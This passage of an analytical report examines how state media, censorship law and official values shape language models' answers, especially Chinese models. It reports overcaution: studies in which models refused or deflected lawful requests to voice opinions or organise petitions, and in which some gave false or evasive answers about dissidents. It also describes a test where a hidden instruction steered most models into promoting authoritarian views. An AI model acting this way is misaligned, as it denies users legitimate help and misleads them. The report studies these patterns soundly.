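Favourable answers in Chinese may instead reflect sincere opinion. Many people in China are proud of their country and satisfied with its government, and they may write more warmly about it than foreigners do. A model that learned from their posts would answer favourably with little influence from state media.

The Llama experiment partly tests this explanation by comparing three sets of documents. Ordinary web text also made the model more favourable, as it would if it expressed sincere pride, and such pride may well explain some of the difference between Chinese and English answers. But scripted news had a stronger effect than ordinary text or unscripted news on similar subjects, so government scripting adds something beyond the usual tone of Chinese writing. Scripted text may be more favourable, or it may repeat the same phrases so consistently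 that a model learns them easily.

The ordinary web text is not a sample of sincere opinion. The researchers removed pages that resembled their two collections of official text, but they could not remove other official writing, restore deleted posts or identify people who had written praise out of caution. In the invented example above, this would be like removing some of the 250 official posts and treating all the remaining posts as what people think. The experiment cannot show how much of the ordinary text's effect comes from sincere pride, self-censorship or false praise. Schooling and newspapers may also have shaped the opinions of some people whose praise is sincere.

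Two of the audits provide evidence that sincerity is not the whole explanation. Danish and Finnish answers are not more favourable than English ones, though they should be if people everywhere simply wrote warmly about home. However, free newspapers compete for readers partly with bad news, so text from a free country may be more negative than its people are. Several models also gave more favourable answers about Russia and North Korea in Chinese than in English. Official goodwill is a likelier source of those answers than popular affection, since Chinese internet users have mocked the North Korean leader so often that censors blocked their nickname for him.

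Waight and colleagues acknowledge that each of their six studies alone has other possible explanations, and argue that state control of the media best explains all six together. They seem right that official text has some influence on models' answers, but the studies do not establish how much of the models' favourable tone in Chinese comes from official text and how much from sincere belief. A stronger test would have the same people write about their government twice, once publicly and once with a credible promise of secrecy, and then train a model on each set.

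An earlier study, *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias* (Yang and Roberts, 2021), did have a comparison text that the Chinese government does not censor. It compared Baidu Baike, an online encyclopedia run by a Chinese company, with the Chinese-language Wikipedia, which China blocks. Language models were much less capable then, and the study used word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers. Words used in similar contexts have similar lists, so a researcher can measure whether "democracy" is closer to favourable or unfavourable adjectives.

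Embeddings from Baidu Baike linked democracy with more negative words than those from Wikipedia did, and linked the Communist Party and surveillance with more positive ones. Yang and Roberts then used each set of embeddings in a program that sorted news headlines into positive and negative. Both programs learned from the same labelled headlines but made different errors on political subjects. Censorship of an encyclopedia could therefore affect a tool that has no obvious connection to the encyclopedia.

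This comparison also has a weakness, because many contributors to the Chinese Wikipedia live in Taiwan, Hong Kong or further abroad. The two encyclopedias therefore differ in who wrote them as well as in what their contributors could safely write. Surveys of emigrants have the same problem.

### Languages with little other text

State media is likely to influence a model more in languages with little other writing online. In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) measured how common state media is in FineWeb, another large open training set. They found 118 million articles in 114 languages from the websites of state-run and state-funded news organisations, and used an existing database to label each organisation as editorially independent, like the BBC, or state-controlled, like Russia's RT.

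| Language | Share of web pages from state media (per cent) | Of those, from controlled outlets (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| Uyghur | 17.8 | 58.5 |
| Belarusian | 7.8 | 59.9 |
| Norwegian Nynorsk | 7.7 | 0 |
| Serbian (Latin script) | 7.0 | 95.5 |
| Khmer | 6.8 | 85.1 |
| Arabic | 5.3 | 83.3 |

Multiplying the two figures for Uyghur shows that controlled outlets supplied about 10 per cent of all pages in the language. The Chinese government may not have written all of these, because the database also counts American government broadcasters as state media and has labelled them as controlled since 2025. One of them, Radio Free Asia, has published a great deal in Uyghur about repression in Xinjiang. Surveys rarely reach Uyghurs, so a developer who wanted a model to reflect their values would have to rely heavily on text, much of it from governments that disagree about them.

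The equivalent share is 1.0 per cent for Russian and 0.2 per cent for Chinese. The Chinese figure is far smaller than the 1.64 per cent in CulturaX, but Li and colleagues counted pages on the news organisations' own websites, while Waight and colleagues counted official wording wherever it appeared. Only 12 per cent of Waight and colleagues' matches came from known government or news sites, and 12 per cent of 1.64 is also about 0.2. The close agreement is partly luck, since the datasets and lists of sites differ, but it still illustrates how much a search by website can miss.

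English is less exposed, since state media of every kind supplied only 0.19 per cent of its pages in 2025. Among those pages, though, the share from controlled outlets rose from 39 per cent in 2013 to 93 per cent in 2025. Part of the rise comes from relabelling the American broadcasters, but under the 2022 labels the share still rose from 33 to 82 per cent. In 2016 controlled outlets published far more pages. In 2024 many independent outlets began to block the programs that collect training data, while most controlled outlets did not. Newspapers that depend on subscriptions have good reason to keep their articles out of a free dataset, unlike governments that want foreigners to read their views.

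State media can also affect a model after training, because many chatbots search for documents and use them to answer questions. When Li and colleagues supplied a country's state media to models answering questions about disputed territory, the answers moved towards that country's claims. English-language articles, which governments write mainly for foreigners, had the strongest effect.

### Filtering out propaganda

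A developer can try to remove propaganda from the training data. *TildeOpen LLM* (Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues, 2026) describes how Tilde, a Latvian language technology company, did this for a model covering 34 European languages. Russian was among the company's priority languages, but Bergmanis and colleagues argue that Russian state media spread falsehoods across the public web and into AI systems.

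Tilde first removed pages from blacklisted websites, including sites that European authorities had banned for spreading propaganda. Latvia's media regulator keeps one such list. The remaining text still contained much hostility to Ukraine and the West, as one might expect if official wording spreads in Russia as it does in China. Tilde therefore used a statistical method to sort the Russian documents into 200 groups, based on which words tend to occur together, and discarded the groups whose keywords concerned geopolitics, history, war or LGBT people. This removed about 5 per cent of the Russian documents.

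A Latvian school or ministry would not want a model that repeats Russian claims about Ukraine, and leaving text out is much easier than correcting a model afterwards. Nobody could read billions of words to judge each document.

But the second step selects documents by subject, regardless of the opinion they express. An exiled Russian journalist's report on the bombing of a Ukrainian city uses many of the same words as the state's version, so the filter is likely to discard both. Suppose 70 of every 100 Russian documents about the war follow the official line. A blacklist that removed half of those 70 would leave 35 documents that follow the official line and 30 that don't, reducing the official share from 70 to 54 per cent. Discarding the whole subject removes both kinds, and the model has to rely on what it has learned in other languages.

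The filter can also remove text that survived censorship. Russian law punishes people for presenting same-sex relationships favourably, so sympathetic writing about LGBT people is already scarce on Russian websites. Removing the whole subject to get rid of hostile text also removes much of the sympathetic writing that remains. The same applies to Russian history, where the government has prosecuted people for contradicting its account of the Second World War. Tilde tested the base model on five benchmarks, which cover grammar, reading comprehension and general knowledge, so the results cannot show how its answers on these subjects changed.

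Filtering makes sense for a model that should give accurate answers about the war, but it is less suitable for one meant to represent Russian opinion, because some of the discarded text expresses what many Russians sincerely think. Frye and colleagues found that Putin is probably about as popular as he appears in the polls, and a model trained without his supporters' writing on war and history could easily underestimate his support.

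## How official values are built into models by rule

Tilde decided for itself what to leave out of its Russian training data. In China, the state makes part of that decision for every company that offers a chatbot to the public, and officials check the result. The developer works from a list of official values and doesn't have to ask people like the schoolteacher what they think.

### What Chinese law requires

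The central rule is the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法). The Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator, issued the Measures in July 2023 with the agreement of six other bodies, including the ministries of education and public security. They took effect that August and cover any service that generates text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China. A university or company that develops a model without offering it to the public is exempt.

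Article 4 requires providers and users to uphold the core socialist values. It forbids them to generate content that incites people to subvert the state, overthrow the socialist system or split the country, or that harms the national image or undermines social stability. The same list covers terrorism, ethnic hatred, pornography and false information. The next clause requires developers to prevent discrimination by ethnicity, belief, sex, age and several other characteristics, including when they select training data. A European regulator might have written the discrimination clause, but probably not the ban on harming the national image.

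The Chinese Communist Party set out twelve core socialist values in 2012: prosperity, democracy, civility and harmony for the nation; freedom, equality, justice and the rule of law for society; and patriotism, dedication, integrity and friendliness for the individual. Most Swedes would probably accept nearly all of them, so the list's effect depends on who interprets the words. Chinese officials apply "democracy" to a system in which the Party leads and voters cannot remove it. A model that upholds democracy in this sense will describe China very differently than a Swedish textbook does.

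*Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) explains that companies whose services could influence public opinion or mobilise people must pass a security assessment and file their algorithms with the regulator before release. According to CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the Spillover Effects of Political Alignment*, 611 services and 306 apps had registered by November 2025. The regulator also inspects companies afterwards. After a campaign in 2025, it publicly reported that the developer BaiChuan had stopped using questionable data sources and that other companies had improved their filters for politically sensitive and pornographic content.

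### How a value becomes a test question

Technical standards turn the law's broad terms, such as "harmony", into checks that a company can carry out. The 2024 standard names more than 30 risks, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University that translated it. Some, such as leaking personal information, would concern regulators in any country. The standard also gives guidelines on how to answer questions about China's political system and history.

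Developers must first sample each source of training data and reject it if more than 5 per cent of the content is illegal or harmful. A forum where six posts in a hundred break the rules is therefore unusable, along with the other 94. The company then checks the combined data and the finished model:

| What the company checks | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training items, read by staff | 4,000 | At least 96 per cent acceptable |
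| Answers to test questions | 1,000 | At least 90 per cent acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 | At least 95 per cent refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 | No more than 5 per cent refused |

A model that refused every question would pass the third check but fail the fourth. The questions it should answer include some on China's political system, history and national heroes, so the company has to produce a model whose answers on these subjects an assessor will accept. The standard therefore influences the content of the model's answers about China as well as what it refuses to answer.

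A final national standard has since replaced the 2024 document and adds much more detail on matters such as personal information and copyright in training data. CSET's translation, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence*, expresses doubt that officials can enforce the new standard's stricter parts while Chinese companies compete so fiercely and release new models so quickly.

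Researchers have also turned official values into data. In 2025 Ping Wu, Yi Zeng and colleagues released the Chinese Values Corpus, which divides twelve core values into 50 narrower ones and then into more than 250,000 rules of conduct. For example, if the core value is patriotism and the narrower one is respect for national symbols, a hypothetical rule might forbid people to boo the national anthem at a football match. A developer could write a scenario in which a fan asks whether to join in the booing, prepare one reply that follows the rule and one that breaks it, and train the model to prefer the first, all without asking football fans what they think.

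The team compared the corpus with people's judgements on six sensitive themes, including surrogacy and suicide. Five Chinese annotators chose the option that matched the corpus 87.5 per cent of the time. Five people are far too few to represent a country, and public and official opinion may well agree on surrogacy, so these answers would be a poor guide to whether people share the official view of protest.

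More recent rules, which took effect in July 2026, cover AI services that imitate a human personality, such as companion chatbots. In a draft published in December 2025, the regulator told providers to train on data that conforms to the core socialist values and reflects traditional Chinese culture. The draft therefore addresses what a model should learn from, while Article 4 of the 2023 Measures mostly lists content that a service must not produce.

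### Refusals and wrong answers

To see how Chinese models behave under these rules, Pan and Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine models from 2023 and 2025. The questions covered events that censors had removed from social media, cases in human rights reports, and Wikipedia pages that China had blocked individually. They asked each model every question in 100 separate conversations.

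| Model | Country | Questions in Chinese refused (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| BaiChuan | China | 60 |
| DeepSeek | China | about 36 |
| Ernie Bot | China | 32 |
| ChatGLM | China | 10 |
| Five models from OpenAI and Meta | United States | 0 to 2.8 |

Chinese models also gave shorter answers, even after Pan and Xu excluded refusals. About 22 per cent of DeepSeek's responses were completely inaccurate, compared with 6 to 10 per cent for the American models. BaiChuan refused most often, but its figure was about 8 per cent, within the American range.

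Some inaccurate answers rejected the question's premise. When asked about the democracy activist Wei Jingsheng, one Chinese model replied that no official information identified him as a democracy activist. Other answers left out the main point, such as one about internet censorship that did not mention blocked websites. One model described Liu Xiaobo, who won the Nobel Peace Prize while in a Chinese prison, as a Japanese scientist who had contributed to nuclear weapons technology. Language models of that period also invented facts about people who posed no political threat, so this example alone is weak evidence of censorship. The difference across 145 questions is much stronger evidence.

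Chinese models refused more often in Chinese than in English, but this difference was much smaller than the difference between Chinese and American models. Training on censored text could cause refusals without any instruction from the state, but if it were the whole explanation, the difference between languages should be far larger. Chinese models also refused much less often on 30 less sensitive topics that people in China can discuss or look up. A general lack of skill or a cautious design would probably have affected those topics too.

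The version of ChatGLM in the study came out before the Measures took effect, and it refused far less often than the three later Chinese models. This hints that the Measures increased refusals. But ChatGLM originated at a university, which may also explain its openness, and a single model is too little evidence to establish the law's effect.

### The same request about China and elsewhere

A high refusal rate may only mean that a model is cautious. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, looked for a more specific pattern by changing one feature of a request at a time. They wrote 72 requests on 18 policy topics in the voice of an ordinary citizen. Half asked for help expressing an opinion and half for help organising other people, for example for a petition, strike or boycott. Half supported the government and half opposed it. Everything requested was lawful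 and non-violent.

Each request had three versions, set in China, a foreign democracy or an invented place, for 216 in all. The versions differed only in the city names and the word for the government. The researchers then tested four Chinese models, four American ones and two smaller models that anyone can download. The table gives the share of English requests that the first two groups refused.

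| Type of request | Chinese models (per cent refused) | American models (per cent refused) |
|---|---|---|
| Set in China | 86.1 | 22.9 |
| Set in a foreign democracy | 24.0 | 0.0 |
| Set in an invented place | 28.5 | 0.3 |
| Organising other people | 59.7 | 15.0 |
| Expressing an opinion | 32.6 | 0.5 |

Kimi, one of the Chinese models, gave detailed advice on organising a petition in a Canadian city. When the researchers substituted Chinese cities, it withheld the advice and directed the user to official channels.

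Chinese models refused 24 per cent of requests to express support for the government and 42 per cent of requests to criticise it. They refused 54 per cent of requests to organise people in support of the government and 66 per cent of requests to organise people against it. They therefore refused to help organise supporters more often than they refused to help express criticism. Refusals rose by only eight points when the researchers asked for help organising something non-political, so organising itself was not the main reason for the refusals.

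Chinese citizens' values do not easily explain this. Most citizens say they support the central government, and the list experiments also find majority support. Fitting a model to either result would not explain a refusal to help with a rally supporting the government. Someone who disliked petitions because they seemed disorderly would presumably dislike them in both Atlanta and Shanghai.

The pattern makes much more sense as a record of what officials fear. In Kuran's model, a march or petition can start a cascade by showing silent critics how many others share their views. People who have organised for one cause can use the same contacts for another. A government therefore has reason to be wary of any crowd it did not assemble. King, Pan and Roberts found that social media censors had a similar priority.

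The models filter more crudely than those censors, who left up most criticism. To test whether the models could distinguish criticism from organising, Liu and colleagues asked the Chinese models to classify the requests instead of carrying them out. The three models that completed this task classified criticism as non-mobilising 95 per cent of the time, so an inability to distinguish the two does not explain their refusals. Perhaps companies make their models refuse broadly because a forbidden answer can bring a penalty, whereas an unnecessary refusal usually does them little harm. The official tests do limit refusals, but only on questions that the company thinks the model should answer.

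In Chinese, requests to organise still produced many more refusals than requests to express an opinion, by 29 points compared with 27 in English. But the gap between China and foreign countries was only about 20 points in Chinese, compared with about 62 in English. One reason is that models often deflected requests in Chinese without openly refusing, for example by recommending official channels. Deflections made up 23 per cent of political answers in Chinese and 2 per cent in English. Counting them as refusals widens the gap in Chinese but still leaves it smaller than in English. Counting only refusals would therefore underestimate how often people writing in Chinese fail to get help.

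### Law, data and design

Chinese law may not account for all of this, because Chinese companies also use different training text, make different design decisions and employ different people to rate answers. Changing "Atlanta" to "Shanghai" shows that the name of the country affects a model's output, but not which of these influences is responsible.

Comparisons between groups of models are weaker still. In a separate test, Liu and colleagues compared requests to help with authoritarian abuses, such as election manipulation, with equally harmful requests that were not political. Chinese models appeared more reluctant to help with the political requests than the non-political ones, by a margin 18 points larger than that of American models. But when the researchers tried every way of dividing the eight models into two groups of four, about a quarter of the divisions produced a difference at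 least as large. The difference between Chinese and American models disappeared when they left out two permissive American models.

Almost every request that the American models refused was about China. The published percentages imply that they refused roughly 45 per cent of the requests to organise people in China, even though the Measures do not govern what an American company offers at home. Like the Chinese models, the American models were more willing to help organise people in support of the government than against it.

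The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) describes a similar pattern for other countries. The board, an independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions, asked ten commercial models for protest flyers and satirical poems about governments and leaders. Most of the models were American. On average, they refused 14 per cent of requests about countries that permit such criticism and 34 per cent of those about countries that restrict it. For China the figure was 45 per cent, according to AEI's *Chilling Political Dissent*. The board sent its requests from Australia, where none of those countries' restrictions applied.

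Google's Gemini 3 Pro refused to write a flyer against the King of Thailand, citing Thai law on insulting the monarchy. Other models cited a general policy against criticising named leaders, but criticised Donald Trump or Charles III when asked. The Oversight Board warns that such explanations are not reliable evidence of why a model refused.

Companies can evidently avoid the pattern. The Next Web's *An Oversight Board study says top AI models are stifling political speech* reports that xAI's Grok 4 Fast and Google's Gemini 3 Flash refused no flyers. The laws that apply to Google cannot explain the difference between Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3 Pro, since Google develops both.

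One possible explanation is concern for the user. When models advised against protesting under restrictive governments, they usually mentioned safety or legal risk and seldom praised the government. An unauthorised march can be dangerous in China even if the marchers are patriotic, so the danger could also explain some of the refusals that Liu and colleagues found. That would be a kinder reason to refuse than censorship, but the refusals would still depend on what the state punishes, and a user in Sydney who wanted a flyer for a demonstration outside an embassy would get no help.

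### Authoritarian leanings in general

A model may refuse to help with a protest in Shanghai without favouring authoritarian government in general. *AuAu*, a set of tests by Einwiller, Klabunde and Lemmerich (2026), measures that preference more directly. It builds on psychological research that breaks authoritarianism down into submission to authority, support for harming people whom authority condemns, and attachment to convention. *AuAu* tested 17 models from China, Russia, Europe and the United States, using only English.

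Every model gave a substantial number of authoritarian answers to questionnaires written for people, such as agreeing that the country needs law and order more than civil rights. They gave far fewer in realistic tasks, such as writing a policy statement about Saudi politics, with a rate below 8 per cent for every model. Country of origin did not predict the results, as the three models that stood out were American, European and Russian.

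Models that chose more authoritarian answers to multiple-choice questions were no more likely to write authoritarian text in the realistic tasks (the correlation was 0.01). When models answered the same questions in their own words, the correlation was 0.65, though this figure is very uncertain because the comparison included only 14 models. The multiple-choice result is a further reason to be careful with value profiles, since developers commonly use such questions to compare models with a country's people.

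Einwiller and colleagues also gave each model a short instruction, hidden from users, to promote authoritarian views. It worked on 15 of the 17 models. The exceptions were Claude Haiku 4.5, which is American, and YandexGPT 5 Lite, which is Russian. A government or company might therefore be able to make a model express official values with a similar instruction, without special training data.

Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2026) found in *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* that a model's origin does matter. They had 19 models describe 3,991 political figures and judged how favourable each description was. The results differed between models from China, Russia, Arab countries and the West, and also between Chinese models aimed at domestic users and those aimed at international users. This need not contradict *AuAu*, because opinions about particular politicians are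 different from a general preference for obedience, and a model could easily have one without the other.

Models' answers also depend on the language of the question. *Democratic or Authoritarian?* (Guzman Piedrahita, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models in English and Mandarin with the F-scale, a 1950 questionnaire that measures authoritarian attitudes on a scale from 1 to 6. All eight scored higher in Mandarin, although the difference was statistically significant for only four. Most scores were below the midpoint of 3.5, so the models generally rejected authoritarian statements in both languages.

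The same team asked eight models 39 questions about each of 197 national leaders and converted the answers to a score from −1 (unfavourable) to +1 (favourable). In English, every model rated democratic leaders above authoritarian ones, by 0.17 on average. In Mandarin, the average gap narrowed to 0.11, though it did not narrow for Gemini or Grok. All eight models rated authoritarian leaders more favourably in Mandarin than in English, but most also rated democratic leaders more favourably, so part of the change may be a generally warmer tone.

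Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues then asked the language models to name role models of 222 nationalities. Of the political figures named, 36 per cent were authoritarian in English and 42 per cent in Mandarin. Some models may have treated "role model" as meaning any famous leader. When the researchers defined the term as someone who benefits others, authoritarian figures still appeared, but less often.

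These results don't show whose values the Mandarin answers express. One F-scale statement is that obedience and respect for authority are the most important virtues for children to learn, which is similar to two of the questions used to make the cultural map. A model that agrees with it in Mandarin may have learned this from parents who sincerely believe it, from state newspapers, or from both. The researchers also suggest that translation may blur some of the differences between democratic and authoritarian leaders.

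### The reasons governments give

The Chinese government gave three reasons for the 2023 Measures in an official interview, *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》答记者问*. The first was to carry out the Party leadership's instructions, including Xi's call to encourage general-purpose AI and innovation while guarding against risks. The second was that generative AI had brought new opportunities but also false information, breaches of privacy, threats to data security, and discrimination. The third was to implement existing laws, protecting national security, the public interest and people's legal rights.

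On this account, development and security deserve equal weight, and the exemption for research shows that the state does not want to hold the technology back. Much of this is reasonable, since chatbots do invent facts and leak personal data. But these reasons support some parts of Article 4 much better than others. For example, preventing discrimination does not require a ban on harming the national image. None of the three reasons rests on evidence that Chinese people hold the twelve official values.

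Democracies also prescribe values for AI. In July 2025 President Trump signed the executive order "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". Under the order, federal agencies may buy only language models that follow two principles. The first is truth-seeking, which means giving accurate answers and acknowledging uncertainty. The second is ideological neutrality, which means developers should not deliberately build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

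The order states that Americans need reliable answers and that some developers had sacrificed accuracy to ideology. It cites a model that changed the race or sex of historical figures, including popes and the Founding Fathers, when users asked for pictures of them. That was an error, and a government has an obvious interest in buying accurate software. But the order also calls diversity, equity and inclusion an ideological dogma. Many Americans would dispute that description, so an official who enforces neutrality has to take a side on what counts as neutral.

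The American order is much narrower than the Chinese Measures. It covers models the government buys, and it states that the government should hesitate to regulate what private companies sell to others. A company that ignores it may lose a federal contract but can keep offering its chatbot to the public, including to people who want help criticising the president. The order could still affect ordinary users, because a company may find it cheaper to adjust one model for everyone than to maintain a separate version for the government.

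## Whether a model should follow voiced, private or official values

When the law leaves a company free to choose, the company has to decide whether its model should follow official values, the values people voice or the ones they hold in private. The choice matters most when these differ. In a hypothetical country, a woman legally needs permission from a male guardian, usually her father or husband, to take a job. A 24-year-old with a job offer asks a chatbot whether women should need this permission. In surveys, 75 per cent of adults say they should, but only 45 per cent do when researchers conceal each person's answer.

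A model that gave the majority's answer would say yes if it were fitted to voiced values and no if it were fitted to private ones. A model that followed official values would also say yes. This match between voiced and official values is little evidence that people privately agree with the official answer, because they may be repeating it out of fear of the government.

### Voiced values

Anyone can check a model against voiced values. If the developer got a figure wrong, a critic can download the survey, count the answers and show the error.

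Following voiced values also respects what people have chosen to say. If a man tells an interviewer that he supports the guardian rule and a foreign company decides he didn't mean it, the company is overruling him about his own mind. If he was pretending, he presumably had reasons for keeping his real opinion to himself.

The user also has to live among people who act on voiced values. A neighbour who privately thinks the rule absurd may still report her for breaking it, because others might ask why he kept quiet. The 75 per cent may therefore be a better guide to her risks than the 45 per cent figure. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) gives a more general reason for following a community's moral beliefs. Shared ideals help people cooperate and keep their relationships stable, so aligning AI with those ideals may be prudent.

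The main objection to following voiced values is that it treats answers given under threat as consent. Courts do not enforce a contract signed at gunpoint. In the invented country, at least 30 adults in every 100 say yes to an interviewer but would say no in secret. A developer who counts their answers as support in effect gives at least 30 extra votes to the people who frighten them.

The objection is weaker when the pressure is milder. Almost everyone adjusts what they say to suit the people around them, and a man who stops defending the guardian rule because his daughters argue with him has not been coerced. The objection is much stronger where people could lose their jobs or their freedom for giving the wrong answer.

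### Private values

Democracies already treat private preferences as the ones that count. They hold elections by secret ballot so that employers, relatives and officials cannot punish anyone for a vote, and the result stands even if voters said something different in public. A model meant to serve a country's people seems to need preferences collected with the same protection.

But a developer can only infer private values, often with the help of foreign researchers. A list experiment with 2,000 respondents has a margin of error of about 8 points, so the invented country's 45 per cent could be anything from 37 to 53. The developer could not tell whether most people privately oppose the rule, and might rely on their own assumptions instead. Truex describes a study by Jee and Zhang in which about 42 per cent of Chinese respondents opposed the present authoritarian system, but about half of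 those critics also rejected multi-party democracy. A developer who assumed that hidden critics want Western institutions would be wrong about many of them.

Revealing private values can also endanger the people who hold them. *Differential Privacy Protected Preference Alignment on Survey Derived Data* (2026) warns that privacy risks may remain when developers train models on World Values Survey answers, even though the survey is anonymous. It simulates an attack that infers how a group answered, and compares ways of adding random errors to the data as protection. One of these is called randomised response. Suppose a program keeps each yes-or-no answer with a probability of three-quarters and reverses it otherwise. If a share p of people answered yes, the share of yes answers in the altered data is about

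0.75p + 0.25(1 − p) = 0.25 + 0.5p.

When p is 0.45, this comes to 0.475. Nobody can be sure how any one person answered, but anyone who knows the rule can work backwards to the 45 per cent. The police can send more officers to a town where most people privately oppose the guardian rule without knowing any names. Adding enough random error to hide the town's opinion from the police would also hide it from the developer.

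Even an accurate figure might not be a good guide to what a model should do. Suppose 60 per cent of men and 30 per cent of women privately support the guardian rule, an average of 45 per cent. The developer has to decide whether men's opinions should count as much as women's on a rule that restricts only women. Gabriel points out that people have preferences about how others should live, and that counting these automatically can restrict other people's freedom. Some of the women in favour may have adaptive preferences, formed by adjusting to a rule they could not change.

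One response is to aim at what people would want if they were well informed and free to discuss it. Gabriel agrees that this would avoid mistakes due to missing information. But the developer would have to filter people's actual preferences before they reached the model, and a fully informed person can still want to harm others. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2024) add in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that it is unclear how an assistant should treat preferences that have adapted to an oppressive environment. Nobody can observe what the invented country would think after a generation with a free press, so a developer who tried to work it out would rely heavily on their own opinions.

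### Official values

Every state sets some public norms without each citizen's consent. A government can argue that a chatbot with millions of users is a public matter too, and that a foreign engineer has no better claim than an official to decide what the chatbot should tell people about marriage or work.

Gabriel takes seriously a version of this argument in which AI is aligned with the principles of justice that the surrounding society endorses. Following the political philosopher John Rawls, he allows that non-liberal societies may endorse their own principles, provided those principles have the right kind of support.

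A repressive government cannot easily show that it meets this condition. The government of the invented country could point to the 75 per cent, but if it punishes people who disagree, the figure partly reflects fear of punishment. If people could object safely and still backed the guardian rule, that would be good evidence of consent. Without that freedom, neither the government nor its critics can be sure how much consent there is. Gabriel also denies that governing a territory gives anyone the right to decide how AI is used there. He thinks developers may need to build in limits against oppressive practices even where most people support those practices.

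A government might reply that its authority comes from results, such as safety and rising incomes, not from consent. Even if that is right, it justifies less than governments usually claim for their official values. It might give the user a reason to obey the guardian law, but it does not show that the law is good. A model can accurately tell her what the law requires and what the penalties are without adding that women ought to need permission. Some governments forbid even that neutrality, and a company must then either comply or leave the market.

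### Fair procedures, roles and rights

Others think neither preferences nor commands should be the standard. *Justice After Identity* (2026) argues that human preferences are evidence about how to align a model but do not settle the question. A standard that would settle it still has to be found.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that an AI system should follow the norms of the role it performs. A self-driving car should follow the rules of the road, and a general assistant should do what a good assistant would do. In their account, a good assistant helps people make an informed choice without assuming it knows what they value or which option is best, and it avoids manipulating them or harming others. A chatbot built this way could explain guardianship law, describe the arguments on each side, and help the user think about what would happen if she took the job, without having to represent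 the nation's views on guardianship.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want people to negotiate the norms for what a good assistant does, and to settle on standards that nobody affected could reasonably reject. A woman has a strong reason to reject a rule that makes her ask for a guardian's permission when no man has to, however many people support it. A traditionalist would reply that the rule protects her and that her objection is unreasonable, so the standard depends heavily on what counts as reasonable. Rawls's veil of ignorance, which Gabriel applies to AI, is meant to help with such disputes by having people choose principles without knowing their own beliefs or position in society. Someone who did not know whether she would be a guardian or need one would take a considerable risk by choosing this rule.

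A related proposal focuses on how principles are chosen. Gabriel and Keeling, in *A Matter of Principle?* (2025), argue that developers need to justify an AI system to the people it affects, and that the right principles are those that result from a fair process. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) likewise favours principles that a society has deliberated over and actively endorsed, and allows them to vary somewhat with local customs.

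Preference falsification is a serious problem for this proposal. If officials attended a citizens' assembly on guardianship in the invented country, members would have the same reasons to lie as survey respondents, and perhaps stronger ones, since their neighbours would be listening. The assembly could follow every rule of fair debate and still endorse the official position. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) makes the wider objection that agreement on a procedure leaves other causes of misalignment in place.

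Basic rights depend less on what people dare to say. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights includes free choice of employment and rules out distinctions by sex, so it clearly answers the user's question. Gabriel argues that human rights have support in African, Islamic, Western and Confucian thought, though for different reasons, and notes that protections against interference have wider support than claims to goods and services. The guardian rule interferes with a woman who already has a job offer, so those protections are enough to condemn it.

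However, models do not apply such rights consistently. In *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?*, Samway, Takagi and colleagues (2026) gave eleven models 144 hypothetical scenarios, in eight languages, in which a government restricts a right. They scored the written answers from 1 (strong rejection of the restriction) to 5 (strong endorsement). The models accepted limits on the declaration's economic, social and cultural rights, which include the right to work, more readily than limits on its political and civil rights. Most models endorsed restrictions more in Chinese and Hindi than in English, and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 averaged 2.82 in Spanish and 4.6 in Hindi. A one-sentence instruction to defend either individual rights or government authority also shifted the scores considerably.

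Respecting rights may also conflict with representing a culture. In *Should LLMs be WEIRD?*, Zhou, Constantinides and Quercia (2025) had five older models answer World Values Survey questions. They then used three of them to check all the answers against the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and charters from Asia, Africa and the Arab world. Models whose answers were less like those of rich Western democracies were 2 to 4 per cent more likely to give answers that violated rights, especially on gender. For example, some agreed that a husband should always know where his wife is.

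Preference falsification could make this conflict look worse than it is. In the invented country, people support the guardian rule by 75 to 25 in public and oppose it by 55 to 45 in secret. A developer who used only the survey would think that respecting women's rights meant overriding the nation's values. Most young Saudi husbands privately supported women working but underestimated how many others did, which suggests that real cases exist. But private opinion will not always be more liberal than public opinion, and a developer who defends rights should be prepared to defend them in those cases too.

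### The charge of selective doubt

Sceptics of preference falsification can reply that people who discount favourable answers only in countries they dislike are biased. When 95 per cent of Chinese respondents support Xi, foreign researchers look for signs that they were afraid to answer honestly, but few people suspect Danes of lying when most of them say they trust their government. A developer who reasons this way can replace any national opinion they dislike with one they prefer and claim that it reflects the population's private values.

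Truex draws on several studies to conclude that surveys inflate support for the Chinese Communist Party, but he adds that no leader has an approval rating of 95 per cent. That is plausible, but anyone who assumes it would reject even an accurate poll showing that a leader was that popular. Sceptics can also point to the four-point gap that Tang found in China and to the low rates of skipped questions in many authoritarian countries. Truex estimates that about 10 per cent of people in China are uncomfortable revealing their attitudes to the regime in surveys. Younger Chinese people skip sensitive questions about as rarely as people in Western democracies.

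A symmetrical rule would meet the charge. A developer should discount an answer only when people risk a penalty for giving the opposite one, and only by as much as a test with protected answers supports. The rule should be the same for every country and for liberal and conservative answers alike. Let D be the share who give an answer when asked directly and L the list estimate, and let D₀ and L₀ be the same figures for a harmless placebo. The estimated falsification is

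F = (D − L) − (D₀ − L₀),

and the adjusted figure is D − F. If F is negative, people have understated their agreement and the adjusted figure goes up.

The table applies the rule to the invented country and to a freer one, where some people hide traditional views to avoid disapproval.

| | Restrictive country: women should need permission | Freer country: women should not need permission |
|---|---|---|
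| Asked directly (per cent) | 75 | 92 |
| List estimate (per cent) | 40 | 80 |
| Gap for the placebo (points) | 5 | 5 |
| Estimated falsification (points) | 30 | 7 |
| Adjusted figure (per cent) | 45 | 85 |

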